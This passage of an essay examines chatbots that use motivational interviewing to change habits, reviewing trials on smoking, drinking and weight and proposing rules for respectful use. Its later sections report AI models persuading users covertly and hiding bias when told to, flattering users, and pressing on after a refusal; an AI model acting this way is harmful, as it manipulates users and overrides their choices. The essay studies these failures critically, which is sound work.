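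If asking questions is what works, that doesn't necessarily count against MI. Questions about what someone dislikes and would change already draw out that person's own reasons, so only the reflections would be unnecessary. The first Roby experiment is harder for defenders to explain, because the neutral version supplied reasons instead of asking people for their own, and motivation rose just as much. The most the two versions had in common was that they got people to think about their smoking for a quarter of an hour.

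It is also possible that neither conversation helped. People who have just discussed quitting know what the researchers hope to hear, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the ratings in both groups. The only way to measure how much is to include a group that answers the same questionnaires without the conversation.

### Whether a plainer style would be more respectful

If larger trials confirm that plain questions work as well as full MI, then selective reflections and summaries, which critics suspect of being manipulative, would have no added benefit to outweigh that concern. A chatbot could ask Marta what she likes about shopping, what she dislikes and what she would change, and thank her for each answer. She could see everything it was doing, and its operator could publish the questions in advance. It also couldn't misrepresent her views, because it wouldn't restate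 them. Brown and colleagues found that their generator sometimes told smokers who wanted to quit that they would like to carry on smoking.

On those assumptions, the plain version would be preferable. But a chatbot can have a plain manner and still aim for a particular outcome. Three of MIBot's five questions are about making a change, so they steer too, though openly. Roby's neutral version listed reasons to quit and gave information without asking, which is arguably less respectful than drawing out a person's own reasons. None of these experiments included a chatbot that gave equal attention to both sides and aimed for no particular outcome, so they can't show what would happen if a chatbot didn't steer.

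If MI and confrontation motivate smokers about equally, the fact that people find MI more understanding doesn't settle which is better, because those ratings measure whether people felt respected. Someone who gets a lecture knows what the lecturer wants and can discount it, while someone who feels understood may not notice the steering. By Blumenthal-Barby's tests, confrontation does better on whether people know how someone is influencing them, and MI does better on what they think of that influence. MI still seems the better choice, because an operator can remedy its fault by telling users how it works. Explaining confrontation wouldn't remedy its fault, since users would still be getting a lecture.

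No one has shown that the styles are equally effective, either. The final gap in intention between Roby's MI and confrontational versions was about 0.12 standard deviations, far too small for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. If the gap is real, an operator with a million users would have to decide whether it justifies the extra steering. Many people would say it does for smoking. The case for the plainer style is stronger for Marta's shopping, where the harm is smaller and more a matter of her own judgement.

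Some of Roby's users valued being made to reflect, others wanted more facts, and the person who typed "You tell me" wanted advice. None of these experiments let people choose, but an operator could ask them at the start whether they would like questions, information or suggestions, and let them switch.

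## Whether the wanting itself goes down

MIBot's users became more confident that they could quit smoking, but a smoker can gain confidence and still crave cigarettes as much as before. Few trials of these chatbots have measured craving, though people who would like to want something less may care about it most.

### Four things a conversation might change

If Marta's conversations about shopping go well, at least four things might change, and one may change without the others.

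| What might change | How Marta might put it | How researchers could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The urge | "I don't feel like shopping tonight." | A rating of craving, from none to extreme |
| The wish to be rid of the urge | "I wish I didn't want to." | Ratings of importance and readiness come closest |
| Confidence in resisting the urge | "I could leave my phone downstairs." | A rating of confidence in various situations |
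| The behaviour | "I bought nothing this week." | A count of purchases, drinks or cigarettes |

The wish to be rid of an urge is a second-order desire, and the usual ratings only approximate it. The importance ruler measures how important it is to someone to change their behaviour. Marta might rate the importance of spending less as a 9 and still be happy to feel tempted, because browsing is fun.

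Motivational interviewing works mainly on people's wish to change, through questions about desire, reasons and need, and on their confidence, through questions about ability. It treats craving as an obstacle. *Engaging Unmotivated Smokers to Move Toward Quitting* (Almusharraf, Rose and Selby, 2020) describes an early chatbot from Toronto that treats craving as one of the reasons people give for smoking, alongside pleasure, stress and routine. For each reason, the chatbot asks about a time when the person felt that way and smoked, a time when they felt that way and didn't, and what made the difference. The aim is to help people resist the urge more often.

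One smoker answered that their ex-husband had been very stressful to live with, but had also made them feel bad about smoking, so they often didn't smoke around him. This person still had the urge to smoke but resisted it out of guilt.

MI could still reduce craving indirectly. If Marta stops opening the apps, she will see fewer things to want, and an urge she keeps ignoring may weaken. But abstaining can also make craving worse for a while. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who tested the Echo app in patients with alcohol use disorder, cite evidence that craving rises during abstinence and peaks at around 60 days. A trial that measures craving at two months could therefore make a successful programme look like a failure.

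### Doing more and having less

Craving matters more when people want to do less of something than when they want to do more of it. A man who manages to walk more has most of what he wanted, but a man who manages to drink less may still be fighting the urge every evening. We can therefore learn little from the improvements in exercise and diet in Hong Kong about whether a chatbot can help reduce cravings.

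Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, reviewed 15 studies published up to mid-2022, not all of them about motivational interviewing. Five were about cutting down or quitting, four of them on smoking and one on alcohol and other drugs. The other ten were about exercise, diet, weight, taking medicine or a healthy lifestyle in general. Some participants in those ten presumably tried to eat less, but none of the 15 studies was about gambling, shopping or phone use. Only four of the 15 were randomised trials, two of them on smoking.

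Both of the later Hong Kong trials aimed to increase a behaviour, as did the four-week test of the Bloom exercise app. The Roby experiments were about smoking, but measured people's intentions a few minutes after the conversation. A trial on teenagers' gaming and social media use was still at the protocol stage in July 2026. Generative chatbots are also being tried for drinking, but the pilot for young adults summarised in the Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* evaluated safety, acceptability and fidelity, not whether people wanted alcohol less.

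Most of the controlled evidence on consuming less comes from studies of tobacco, alcohol and other drugs. In the alcohol and drug trials, motivational interviewing was one of several parts of the treatment.

### Woebot and substance use

Woebot was a text chatbot that told users it was a self-help coach and wasn't human. For people with alcohol or drug problems, its developers combined MI with cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness and dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to cope with strong emotions. One of the most used lessons was on urge surfing, which means watching an urge rise and pass without acting on it.

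Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues first tested this version on 101 American adults for eight weeks, without a control group (*A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)*, 2021). The average craving rating in the app fell from 1.59 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 4. But 82 people rated their cravings in the first week and only 24 in the eighth, and the people who stopped may have been those who were struggling. Among the participants who completed the final survey, about half of the total, the share who were at least moderately bothered by cravings fell from 69% to 47%, and average confidence in resisting urges rose from 46% to 63%.

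The same team then randomly assigned 180 people to get Woebot straight away or go on a waiting list (*A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent*, Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues, 2021). The main outcome was the number of "use occasions" in the past month, which adds up the days on which a person used each of ten substances. A day with both wine and cannabis counts as two.

| Average change over eight weeks | Woebot | Waiting list | p-value |
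| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use occasions in the past month | −9.1 | −3.3 | 0.039 |
| Confidence in resisting urges (0 to 100) | +11.8 | +5.3 | 0.175 |
| Craving in the past week (0 to 4) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.843 |

Craving fell almost as much among people on the waiting list as among those using Woebot, so the fall in the first study probably had little to do with the chatbot. The trial was small, but its estimate was precise enough that any extra reduction from Woebot is unlikely to be more than about half a point. On these figures, Woebot helped people use less but had little or no effect on their craving.

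The four things in Marta's table are still related. Across both groups, people who cut down more tended to report larger falls in craving (a correlation of 0.35), as did people who gained more confidence (0.51). These correlations can't show which change came first, and the fall in craving accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how much people cut down.

The craving question, about how much people were "bothered by cravings or urges", combined how strong an urge is with how much the person minds it. Someone who learns urge surfing may have as many urges as before but mind them less, while someone who has come to wish the urges gone, perhaps through MI, may mind the same urges more. These effects could cancel out, so an unchanged average doesn't prove that the urges stayed the same.

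Even the effect on use is now in doubt. In a 2026 trial, Prochaska and colleagues randomised 258 people to Woebot or to educational material sent by email, and analysed 202 of them. Caplan reproduces the trial's abstract in *Endocannabinoid System Research*, a clinic's blog. Occasions of use fell by 13.6 with Woebot and 12.9 with the emails, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier advantage over the waiting list may have come from having any programme at all, or from people on the list putting off their own efforts. Woebot is no longer available, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*.

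### Drinking, readiness and craving

Two alcohol trials show that the four things don't always go together. *Contrasting a Mobile App With a Conversational Chatbot for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (Dulin, Mertz and colleagues, 2022) compared an existing app, Step Away, with a chatbot version of it. Both versions showed people how their drinking compared with that of others their age, much like Miller's drinker's check-up. Both also helped people set a goal and offered ways to cope with cravings. The main difference was that people had to look for these features in the app, whereas the chatbot led them through each one.

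The researchers analysed results from 150 risky drinkers who had used the app, used the chatbot or waited for 12 weeks. All three groups cut down a great deal, with no significant difference between them. Readiness to change rose most in the chatbot group, but any extra readiness from the chatbot had not led to less drinking than in the other groups by the end of the trial. With about 50 people per group, the pilot could have missed a modest effect.

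People also used the chatbot for less time than the app, an average of 27 days compared with 51, although the team had built the chatbot to keep them engaged. The program asked about cravings every day, but the team did not compare craving between the groups.

Li, Zhang and colleagues made craving their main outcome. They randomly assigned 93 patients in a Chinese hospital to usual treatment, either alone or with ten sessions of the scripted Echo app, which drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness and MI. The MI part used the decisional balance, a neutral weighing of the pros and cons of change, so it may have involved little evoking (drawing out people's own reasons to change).

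Craving was low in hospital and rose in both groups once the patients went home. It rose less in the group that had used the app, with a difference of 1.8 points out of 10 after one month and 2.0 after three. The researchers cite a one-point difference as enough to matter to patients. Motivation for treatment did not differ between the groups. At one month, 49% of the app group and 70% of the control group had relapsed, but by three months the figures were 72% and 74%.

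This is the best evidence so far that a scripted program can reduce craving. But if the program did reduce craving, it doesn't seem to have done so by increasing motivation, which is how MI would work. The app group also slept better by the end of the programme, and lower stress was associated with smaller rises in craving. Mindfulness or help with sleep could explain the result just as well as MI.

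The way the researchers handled missing people also makes craving and relapse look less connected than they may have been. Judging by the relapse percentages, 21 of the 47 people in the app group were missing at three months, compared with 8 of the 46 in the control group. For craving, the main analysis gave missing people their last recorded score, which for some was the low score from hospital, and this favoured the app group. For relapse, it counted everyone missing as having relapsed, which made the app group look worse. Among those who did answer at three months, 50% of the app group and 68% of the control group had relapsed, though this difference was not significant. A different method of filling in the missing craving scores gave similar results, but it assumes that missing people resemble those who stayed, and people who relapse often avoid researchers.

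### Replacing one image with another

Functional imagery training (FIT) combines MI with elaborated intrusion theory, an account of why craving lasts. According to this theory, a thought about food or drink can come to mind spontaneously, and it becomes a craving when the person elaborates on it by imagining the taste, the smell and the relief. This imagining uses working memory, the limited capacity for holding things in mind, so vividly imagining something else should leave less of that capacity for the craving.

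Solbrig, Whalley and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Imagery Training versus Motivational Interviewing for Weight Loss*, describe FIT as MI based on imagery. The therapist listens and reflects as usual, and draws out the person's own goals, but asks the person to imagine each thing as well as talk about it. The steps are roughly these:

1. The therapist explains why imagery matters and lets the person try an image with strong feelings attached.
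2. The person gives reasons for changing, then imagines the results as specific future events.
3. The person recalls an earlier success in the same vivid way.
4. Once committed, the person plans the next few days and imagines carrying out each part, including getting past obstacles.
5. The person picks an everyday action as a cue, and practises imagining the plan and the goal while doing it.
6. When a craving comes, the person deliberately switches from the image of the food to the image of the goal, an exercise called the "Cravings Buster".

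If Marta tried this, she might picture her sister meeting her off the train, and practise imagining it each time she filled the kettle. In the evening, she would bring that image to mind when she caught herself imagining a parcel.

Solbrig and colleagues recruited 141 overweight adults through a free newspaper in Plymouth, England, and randomly assigned them to FIT or ordinary MI. Everyone got an hour in person, a phone call a week later and then shorter calls for six months, at most four hours in all. Neither group got a diet or any advice about food. The staff who took the measurements didn't know which treatment each person had received.

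| Average loss since the start | FIT | MI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight after 6 months | 4.1 kg | 0.7 kg |
| Weight after 12 months | 6.4 kg | 0.7 kg |
| Waist after 6 months | 7.0 cm | 2.7 cm |
| Waist after 12 months | 9.1 cm | 2.5 cm |

The FIT group kept losing weight for six months after the calls stopped, when people in most weight-loss programmes start to regain it. Losing even 2 to 5 kg and keeping it off reduces the risk of heart disease. The poor result for MI is not unusual. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral weight-loss treatment plus motivational interviewing versus attention control*, added two sessions of MI to a weight-loss programme for 135 people and found no difference in how important the change was to participants, or in their confidence or readiness.

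The comparison was not entirely fair, though. The lead researcher delivered both treatments herself. Two of FIT's creators had trained her in it, and she almost certainly knew which result her team hoped for. In the MI sessions, she also avoided language likely to prompt mental images. Ordinary MI doesn't restrict language this way, and a question like "How would you like things to be in a year?" prompts people to picture the answer. The MI group may therefore have received a weaker version than usual. A trial with several therapists who had no stake in FIT would be a fairer test.

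The trial's outcomes were weight and waist size, so it shows that people changed what they did, but not that they craved food less. Solbrig's doctoral thesis reports that FIT raised motivation and confidence more than MI did in the first month. MI also aims to raise both, so FIT may simply do this more effectively. In interviews after six months, people who had received MI wanted the therapist's support to continue and feared relapse, while those who had received FIT described a change of mindset and felt able to carry on alone.

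More direct evidence that imagery can affect craving comes from a different exercise. In *Imaginal retraining decreases craving for high-calorie food in overweight and obese women*, Moritz, Göritz and colleagues (2019) sent a self-help manual to half of 384 women and put the rest on a waiting list. They reported that the exercise reduced craving. Since the women learned the exercise from a manual alone, a chatbot could presumably teach it too.

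FIT counters the desire for a biscuit by strengthening the desire to be fit, so it replaces one want with another that the person prefers. That would suit Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but it doesn't meet the Buddhist aim of craving less altogether.

### What would count as success

The simplest measure of success is fewer or weaker urges. The unwilling addict would be glad to lose the craving, and so would a smoker tired of thinking about cigarettes. But the patients in the Echo trial craved little in hospital and much more at home, so a low craving score may reflect where people are more than any change in them. A weaker urge also isn't always an improvement. Marta enjoys her hour of browsing, and this measure would count a programme as a success even if it left her indifferent to shopping, food and company.

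Urges could also persist but matter less. A former smoker may want a cigarette after dinner, notice the feeling and go on washing up. After twenty years of smoking, this may be a more realistic hope than never wanting one, and it is the aim of urge surfing. To detect this change, researchers would have to ask separately how strong an urge was, how much it bothered the person and whether they acted on it. They would need all three answers, because someone who gives in every evening without regret also isn't bothered by urges.

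A broader standard is whether people end up living in a way they endorse more. This is closest to the aim of MI, and it can't be judged from behaviour alone. *Motivation, self-determination, and long-term weight control* describes a trial by Befort and colleagues in which obese African American women joined a 16-week weight-loss programme with either MI or health education added. Both groups lost weight, but their autonomous motivation fell. They did what the programme asked but valued it less for their own reasons, whether or not they received MI.

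Endorsement is also the outcome a persuasive chatbot could most easily distort, since self-perception might lead people to endorse whatever target the operator chose. Recording people's values beforehand would help, but values can change for good reasons, so a later difference wouldn't prove manipulation.

People want different things from these programmes, so a trial could ask each person at the start what they would count as success, and use that alongside the usual measures. For a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes, the main outcome would be craving. Marta might choose having savings by the summer, a train ticket to her sister's and an evening hour she still enjoys, and she might not mind if she sometimes feels like shopping.

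## What an AI would need in order to use the method without overriding people

A chatbot that Marta had asked for help would do well to aim for savings by the summer, a train ticket and an evening hour she still enjoys. But the operator usually sets the target, in a prompt that applies to every user. A counsellor who steers badly affects one client at a time, whereas a prompt that distorts one conversation in a thousand distorts a thousand a day if the operator has a million daily conversations. The operator can also correct the prompt for everyone in an afternoon, while no one can correct a whole profession that quickly.

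Conversations with software can also happen far more often. Five minutes a day adds up to about 30 hours a year, whereas participants in the Plymouth trial of imagery training got at most four hours in all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that small distortions can compound (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Someone who acts on a judgement that isn't really their own ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and makes their next decision in those circumstances.

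A licensed counsellor also answers to a professional body that can stop them practising, and chatbots have no equivalent. A study by Zainab Iftikhar of Brown University and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News in 2025, listed 15 ethical risks and found that language models acting as counsellors violated professional standards even when prompted to follow an evidence-based method.

### One evening, two chatbots

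Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to help her shop less. It asks what she would like her evenings to be like, and she says she wants the hour to herself, but without ordering anything. The chatbot reflects this back to her and asks what else has helped her switch off. She decides to try a bath and the radio.

An hour later she opens a shop's app to return a jumper, and the shop's chatbot asks how her day has been. "Long," she types. "You've been looking after everyone else," it replies (*complex reflection*). It asks what she would like from the evening, and she mentions a green coat, though she is supposed to be saving. It asks how much she wants the coat, from 0 to 10, and she says six. "Why a six and not a three?" it asks. Her old coat is worn at the cuffs, she says, and there is a wedding in May. "So you need something warm, there's the wedding, and you rarely do anything for yourself," it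 replies. "What do you think you'll do?"

The shop's chatbot has used reflections, a ruler, a summary and a key question, and it hasn't pushed. But its summary leaves out the savings, much as the counsellor's summary in Marta's first conversation left out the fun. Nothing in the technique prevents this use of the method, though Miller and Rollnick forbid it.

Nobody has tested how much a chatbot using MI would sell, but chatbots that persuade in other ways can sell a lot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally,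 27% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61% chose a sponsored book, and only 22% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The participants weren't spending their own money, so they had little reason to resist, and the chatbots' tactics are more telling than their success. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but the tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The models chose when to use each tactic, so the tactics may not have caused the success. Still, the associations suggest that what a chatbot plays down can matter more than what it promotes, which is the critics' worry about selective summaries.

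### Whether models know the method's ethics

A model might refuse to use MI unethically, but the five language models that Haein Kong and Seonghyeon Moon tested in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* often did so when asked. The models knew the method moderately to very well, but they were poor at recognising unethical uses of it in someone else's replies.

The clearest figures come from requests to use MI to sell things. The models refused 62 of 150 such requests (41%), but none of those involving neutral products. Their refusals therefore seem to have depended on the product, whereas the founders' rule is against using MI to sell anything. A model that decides this way might decline to help a bookmaker but would help the shop sell Marta a coat.

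Kong and Moon then tried a "Chain-of-Ethic" prompt, which has the model consider the ethics of a request before it answers. Refusals rose to 107 out of 150, or 71%, and the models also got better at detecting unethical replies. Such a large improvement from a few lines of text suggests that the models could apply the rule once reminded of it. But the operator writes the prompt, and a shop that wants to sell coats has no reason to include those lines. The prompt protects users from a careless operator, but protection from a self-interested one would have to come from the model's training or from the law.

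No one appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The newer benchmark by Zhu and colleagues measures skill at evoking, not ethics. Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to an update, and its results aren't encouraging. All five models followed the instruction to persuade, and they also hid what they were doing when the researchers told them to. When the models hid it, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 41%, but only 15% noticed any bias.

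### Agreeing too readily

A chatbot can also fail people even when its operator has no bad intent. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy, and in a counselling conversation this can easily be mistaken for empathy. In an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances sees only a "very fine line" between the two. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors alone won't solve the problem, because the same reply can be ordinary support in one conversation and harmful reinforcement in another.

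MI has a fairly clear rule, which is to reflect what the person means without endorsing it. If Marta says she has earned a new coat, the chatbot could reflect that with "It feels like a reward for the day" or endorse it with "You've absolutely earned it," and its choice may well affect what she thinks next.

Good evidence shows that endorsement of this kind affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In cases where the community had decided that the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

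In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. In another experiment, the researchers also varied the tone, making replies either warm or machine-like, and found that it made no detectable difference to people's judgements. This suggests that an MI chatbot can be warm without doing this sort of damage, provided it doesn't tell people they are right.

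The models in that study included GPT-4o and others that are now old. A more recent study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, is *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance about their lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. When users pushed back against Claude's answers, the rate was 18%. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations designed around such pushback, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Another Claude model graded the responses for sycophancy, and Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

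The figure for pushback matters most here because people who are ambivalent about a habit push back a great deal, through sustain talk and discord. A chatbot that gives way under pressure will end up agreeing with their reasons against change, at the point where a counsellor would reflect those reasons back and wait.

### Pressing on after a refusal

The opposite failure is to keep seeking change after the person has said no. Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026), in *Never say never*, wrote four lines for an imaginary elderly patient and had ChatGPT play a robot that had come to take the patient to physiotherapy. When the patient said they weren't in the mood, ChatGPT talked about the benefits and offered to make the session more manageable. When the patient refused again, it proposed looking for ways to "boost your motivation". When the patient mentioned a painful knee, it suggested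 that the physiotherapist could adjust the session. It didn't suggest postponing until the patient reported flu.

The robot sounds considerate in each reply, and it begins several with "I understand" or "I hear you", but it never accepts the refusal as an answer. The model was GPT-3.5, which is very old, and its prompt told it to persuade, so the transcript is more useful as an illustration of the failure than as evidence about current assistants. The 27 observers who rated some of the dialogues found the robot more persuasive when its prompt made it assertive, so an operator who tuned a chatbot on such ratings would be training it to pressure people.

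No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put current general-purpose assistants through the same test, but two have looked at related habits. One of them, *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), from the health company Sword Health, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2 act as therapists and found that all three asked probing questions far more often than human clinicians do. Another question, even a gentle one, puts pressure on someone who has already declined to discuss a subject.

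The other study, on values, is *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models on whether they support people's control over their own lives. In one set of tests, a simulated user states an odd preference, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between satisfying it and getting something conventional, such as more money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst on this measure. The tests are artificial, and each consists of a single message. Even so, a model with this habit would also treat a person's preference for her hour of browsing over a larger bank balance as a mistake to correct.

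Fixing one of these failures could make the other worse. Training a model to hold its position when users push back teaches it to flatter less, but may also teach it to accept a refusal less often. Anthropic's study measured only the first effect. A fair test of an MI chatbot would include both users who want approval for a bad idea and users who have made up their minds, and would score how the chatbot responds to each group.

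### Six rules and the evidence for them

Most of what a respectful chatbot would have to do follows from rules that MI counsellors already accept. The table turns them into requirements.

| Requirement | What Marta might read | Has a trial tested it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user names the target | "What, if anything, would you like to change?" | No |
| The chatbot discloses that it will steer, and offers neutral exploration instead | "I'll be drawing out your reasons for cutting down. Would you rather look at both sides equally?" | Disclosure only, and only in selling |
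| It asks before informing | "Would you like to hear what has worked for other people?" | Only along with other differences |
| Its summaries keep the reasons against | "You want some savings, and this is the one hour that's yours." | No |
| It accepts refusal | "All right. I won't raise it again unless you do." | No |
| The user can see and correct the record | A list of the reasons it has noted, which she can edit | No |

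The person, not the chatbot, should name the target of change. Meyer and Elsweiler's trial let people choose among three topics, but everyone had the same choice, so the trial can't show what choosing adds. A stop-smoking chatbot could easily satisfy this rule, because people who look for one have already named the target. A chatbot that a clinic, an employer or a shop presents to everyone could not do so as easily. The chatbot doesn't have to help with every target. If someone names a dangerously low weight, it should refuse honestly rather than draw out their reasons for wanting to reach it. The chatbot should also ask about the target again from time to time, since a person who came to talk about exercise may discover that their job is the problem.

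**Disclosure.** Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books as sponsored. In that group, 56% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of people who got no warning. The difference was not significant, and the true effect could be anything from nothing to a fall of about 12 percentage points. They also ran the two groups some weeks apart.

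This result suggests that openness need not spoil the method, as some developers fear, but also that a notice may not protect users. People who read "Sponsored" learned that a book had a sponsor, but perhaps not that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. A notice to Marta would therefore have to explain what the chatbot does with her words. Offering her a neutral conversation would probably help more than the notice, because it would let her act on what she learned. No trial has offered users that choice.

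**Asking permission.** The Roby experiments can't isolate the effect of asking, because the versions they compared also differed in several other ways.

Including the user's reasons against change in its summaries might make a chatbot less effective, given the evidence on sustain talk and on weighing pros and cons. For example, a chatbot that reminds Marta how much she enjoys shopping may help her less. A simple test would be a large trial of two chatbots that are identical except that one includes these reasons in its summaries and the other omits them. If the trial found no difference in outcomes, there would be little excuse for leaving the reasons out.

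**Accepting refusal.** A refusal can be hard to recognise. "I don't want to talk about this" is one, but "I can't just sit there all evening" is sustain talk, and a chatbot that withdrew at every such doubt couldn't practise MI. When it is unclear which the person means, the chatbot can ask once whether to leave the subject, and do so if they say yes. TAMI, which stops messaging smokers once they have decided to quit and received a referral, should also stop messaging those who decide to go on smoking.

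An AI can warn a person of danger and still respect their choice. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, gives a sample rule that a model should point out any risks the person may have overlooked and then respect their choice. Some people want more than a warning. In *Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, Meywirth, Janson and Söllner showed eight people a sample MI conversation and interviewed them about being coached this way. All of them thought autonomy was important, and one objected to a "paternalistic attitude" about soft drinks, but another wanted a coach who was "very strict". A person can consent to being pushed, as long as they can change their mind later and the pushing then stops.

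An AI would need to let users correct what it records about them. Versions of MIBot have misstated what smokers felt or wanted. Human counsellors make such mistakes too, but their clients usually correct them aloud. A chatbot that stores its mistakes may build on them for months. Jörke and colleagues report that users of the exercise app Bloom could ask its chatbot to change their weekly plan, which is a step in this direction. But a plan is easier to correct than an account of one's motives, and the trial didn't test the effect of editing.

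Writing these rules into a prompt may not be enough. When Baldo and colleagues listed ten therapeutic moves in the models' instructions, the models' behaviour barely changed. When each model had to pick a move explicitly before replying, its mix of moves was about twice as close to that of human clinicians. Something similar might work when a user declines. The program could remove evoking from the model's options and restore it only if the user returns to the subject.

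### Measuring more than behaviour

A trial of such a chatbot would need to measure whether it overrides people. Counting purchases, cigarettes or steps can't show this, because bullying people may also change those numbers.

Evaluators should first measure autonomous motivation, on which the Hong Kong exercise trial collected data with an existing questionnaire. They should ask about felt pressure separately, for example whether the person felt free to say that they didn't want to change. Someone other than the chatbot should ask this question, because Auricle's users rated their readiness much higher when Auricle was asking.

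Satisfaction is a poor substitute for either. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, although it had distorted their judgement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe signs more often than average.

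Even ratings of motivation can mislead. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025), people felt more motivated by a language model that had seen only a few sample dialogues than by a system its developers had built to follow MI more closely. The developers suspect that fluent writing impressed people more than good counselling did. They may be right, but they have a stake in that explanation, and the simpler system may just have been more motivating.

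Expert reviewers can't fully make up for this by reading transcripts. Baldo and colleagues asked five licensed psychologists to label therapists' moves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 for questions but only 0.19 for supporting change, a category that includes drawing out the client's own reasons. The second figure is rough because there were few examples of that move. But if experts can hardly agree on when a therapist is drawing out a client's reasons, they will also have trouble judging consistently whether the therapist has gone too far.

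The most informative measure would be whether people stand by the change months later, once they know how the chatbot steered them. Researchers could ask people after six months whether they are glad they changed, then show them their transcripts, point out what the chatbot reflected back and what it left out, and ask again. This would let researchers measure what people think of the influence when they know about it, which is one of Blumenthal-Barby's questions. It would also pick up regrets like those Sharma and colleagues found among people who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude, some of whom said afterwards, "It wasn't me."

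Salvi and colleagues ran a version of this that took minutes instead of months. They let people swap their chosen book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their books still kept them after the reveal. That seems too generous, because only about a third of people in any group had kept their book before the reveal, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them gave it up. Most people also preferred a dollar to a book that typically sells for seven dollars, so few of them can have been very convinced.

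Detecting differences like these requires large trials. If 80% of people endorsed the change after one version of a chatbot and 75% after another, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Company rules and laws

Some of the rules that large AI companies publish for their models' behavior bear directly on MI. According to Anthropic's study, Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act, calls for guidance that is honest and preserves users' autonomy, and the company has begun to monitor both. The January 2026 version of the constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An MI chatbot could pass that test only if its operator were willing to tell Marta how the summaries work.

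The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as steering. Selective emphasis is a fair description of what an MI counsellor does. When Marta has named the target, the agenda is hers and the rule doesn't seem to apply. When a shop has named it, the agenda is the operator's, and company rules come under the most pressure because operators are also the companies' customers. Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against the users it is talking to. A model would need good judgement to decide whether selling Marta a coat she half wants counts as turning against her, and Kong and Moon's results give some reason to doubt that models have it.

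Whether a law on AI therapy covers a chatbot depends mostly on what its operator says it is. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, but exempted self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. The chatbot that helps Marta shop less could be covered or exempt, depending on how its operator describes it. The law almost certainly wouldn't apply to the shop's chatbot, because it isn't presented as treatment.

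A Utah law from the same year addresses the problem more directly. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to label advertising, and it restricts using what people type to target ads at them. That restriction would stop Marta's chatbot from using her worries about evenings to sell her something. But this law too covers only chatbots that people would take to be offering mental health care.

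The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach, since it applies to shops as well as clinics. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Buying one coat probably isn't significant harm. A year of evenings with a chatbot that remembers every reason Marta has given for buying might be, but she would have to show that the chatbot had impaired her decisions. That could be difficult, because the transcripts would consist largely of her own words.
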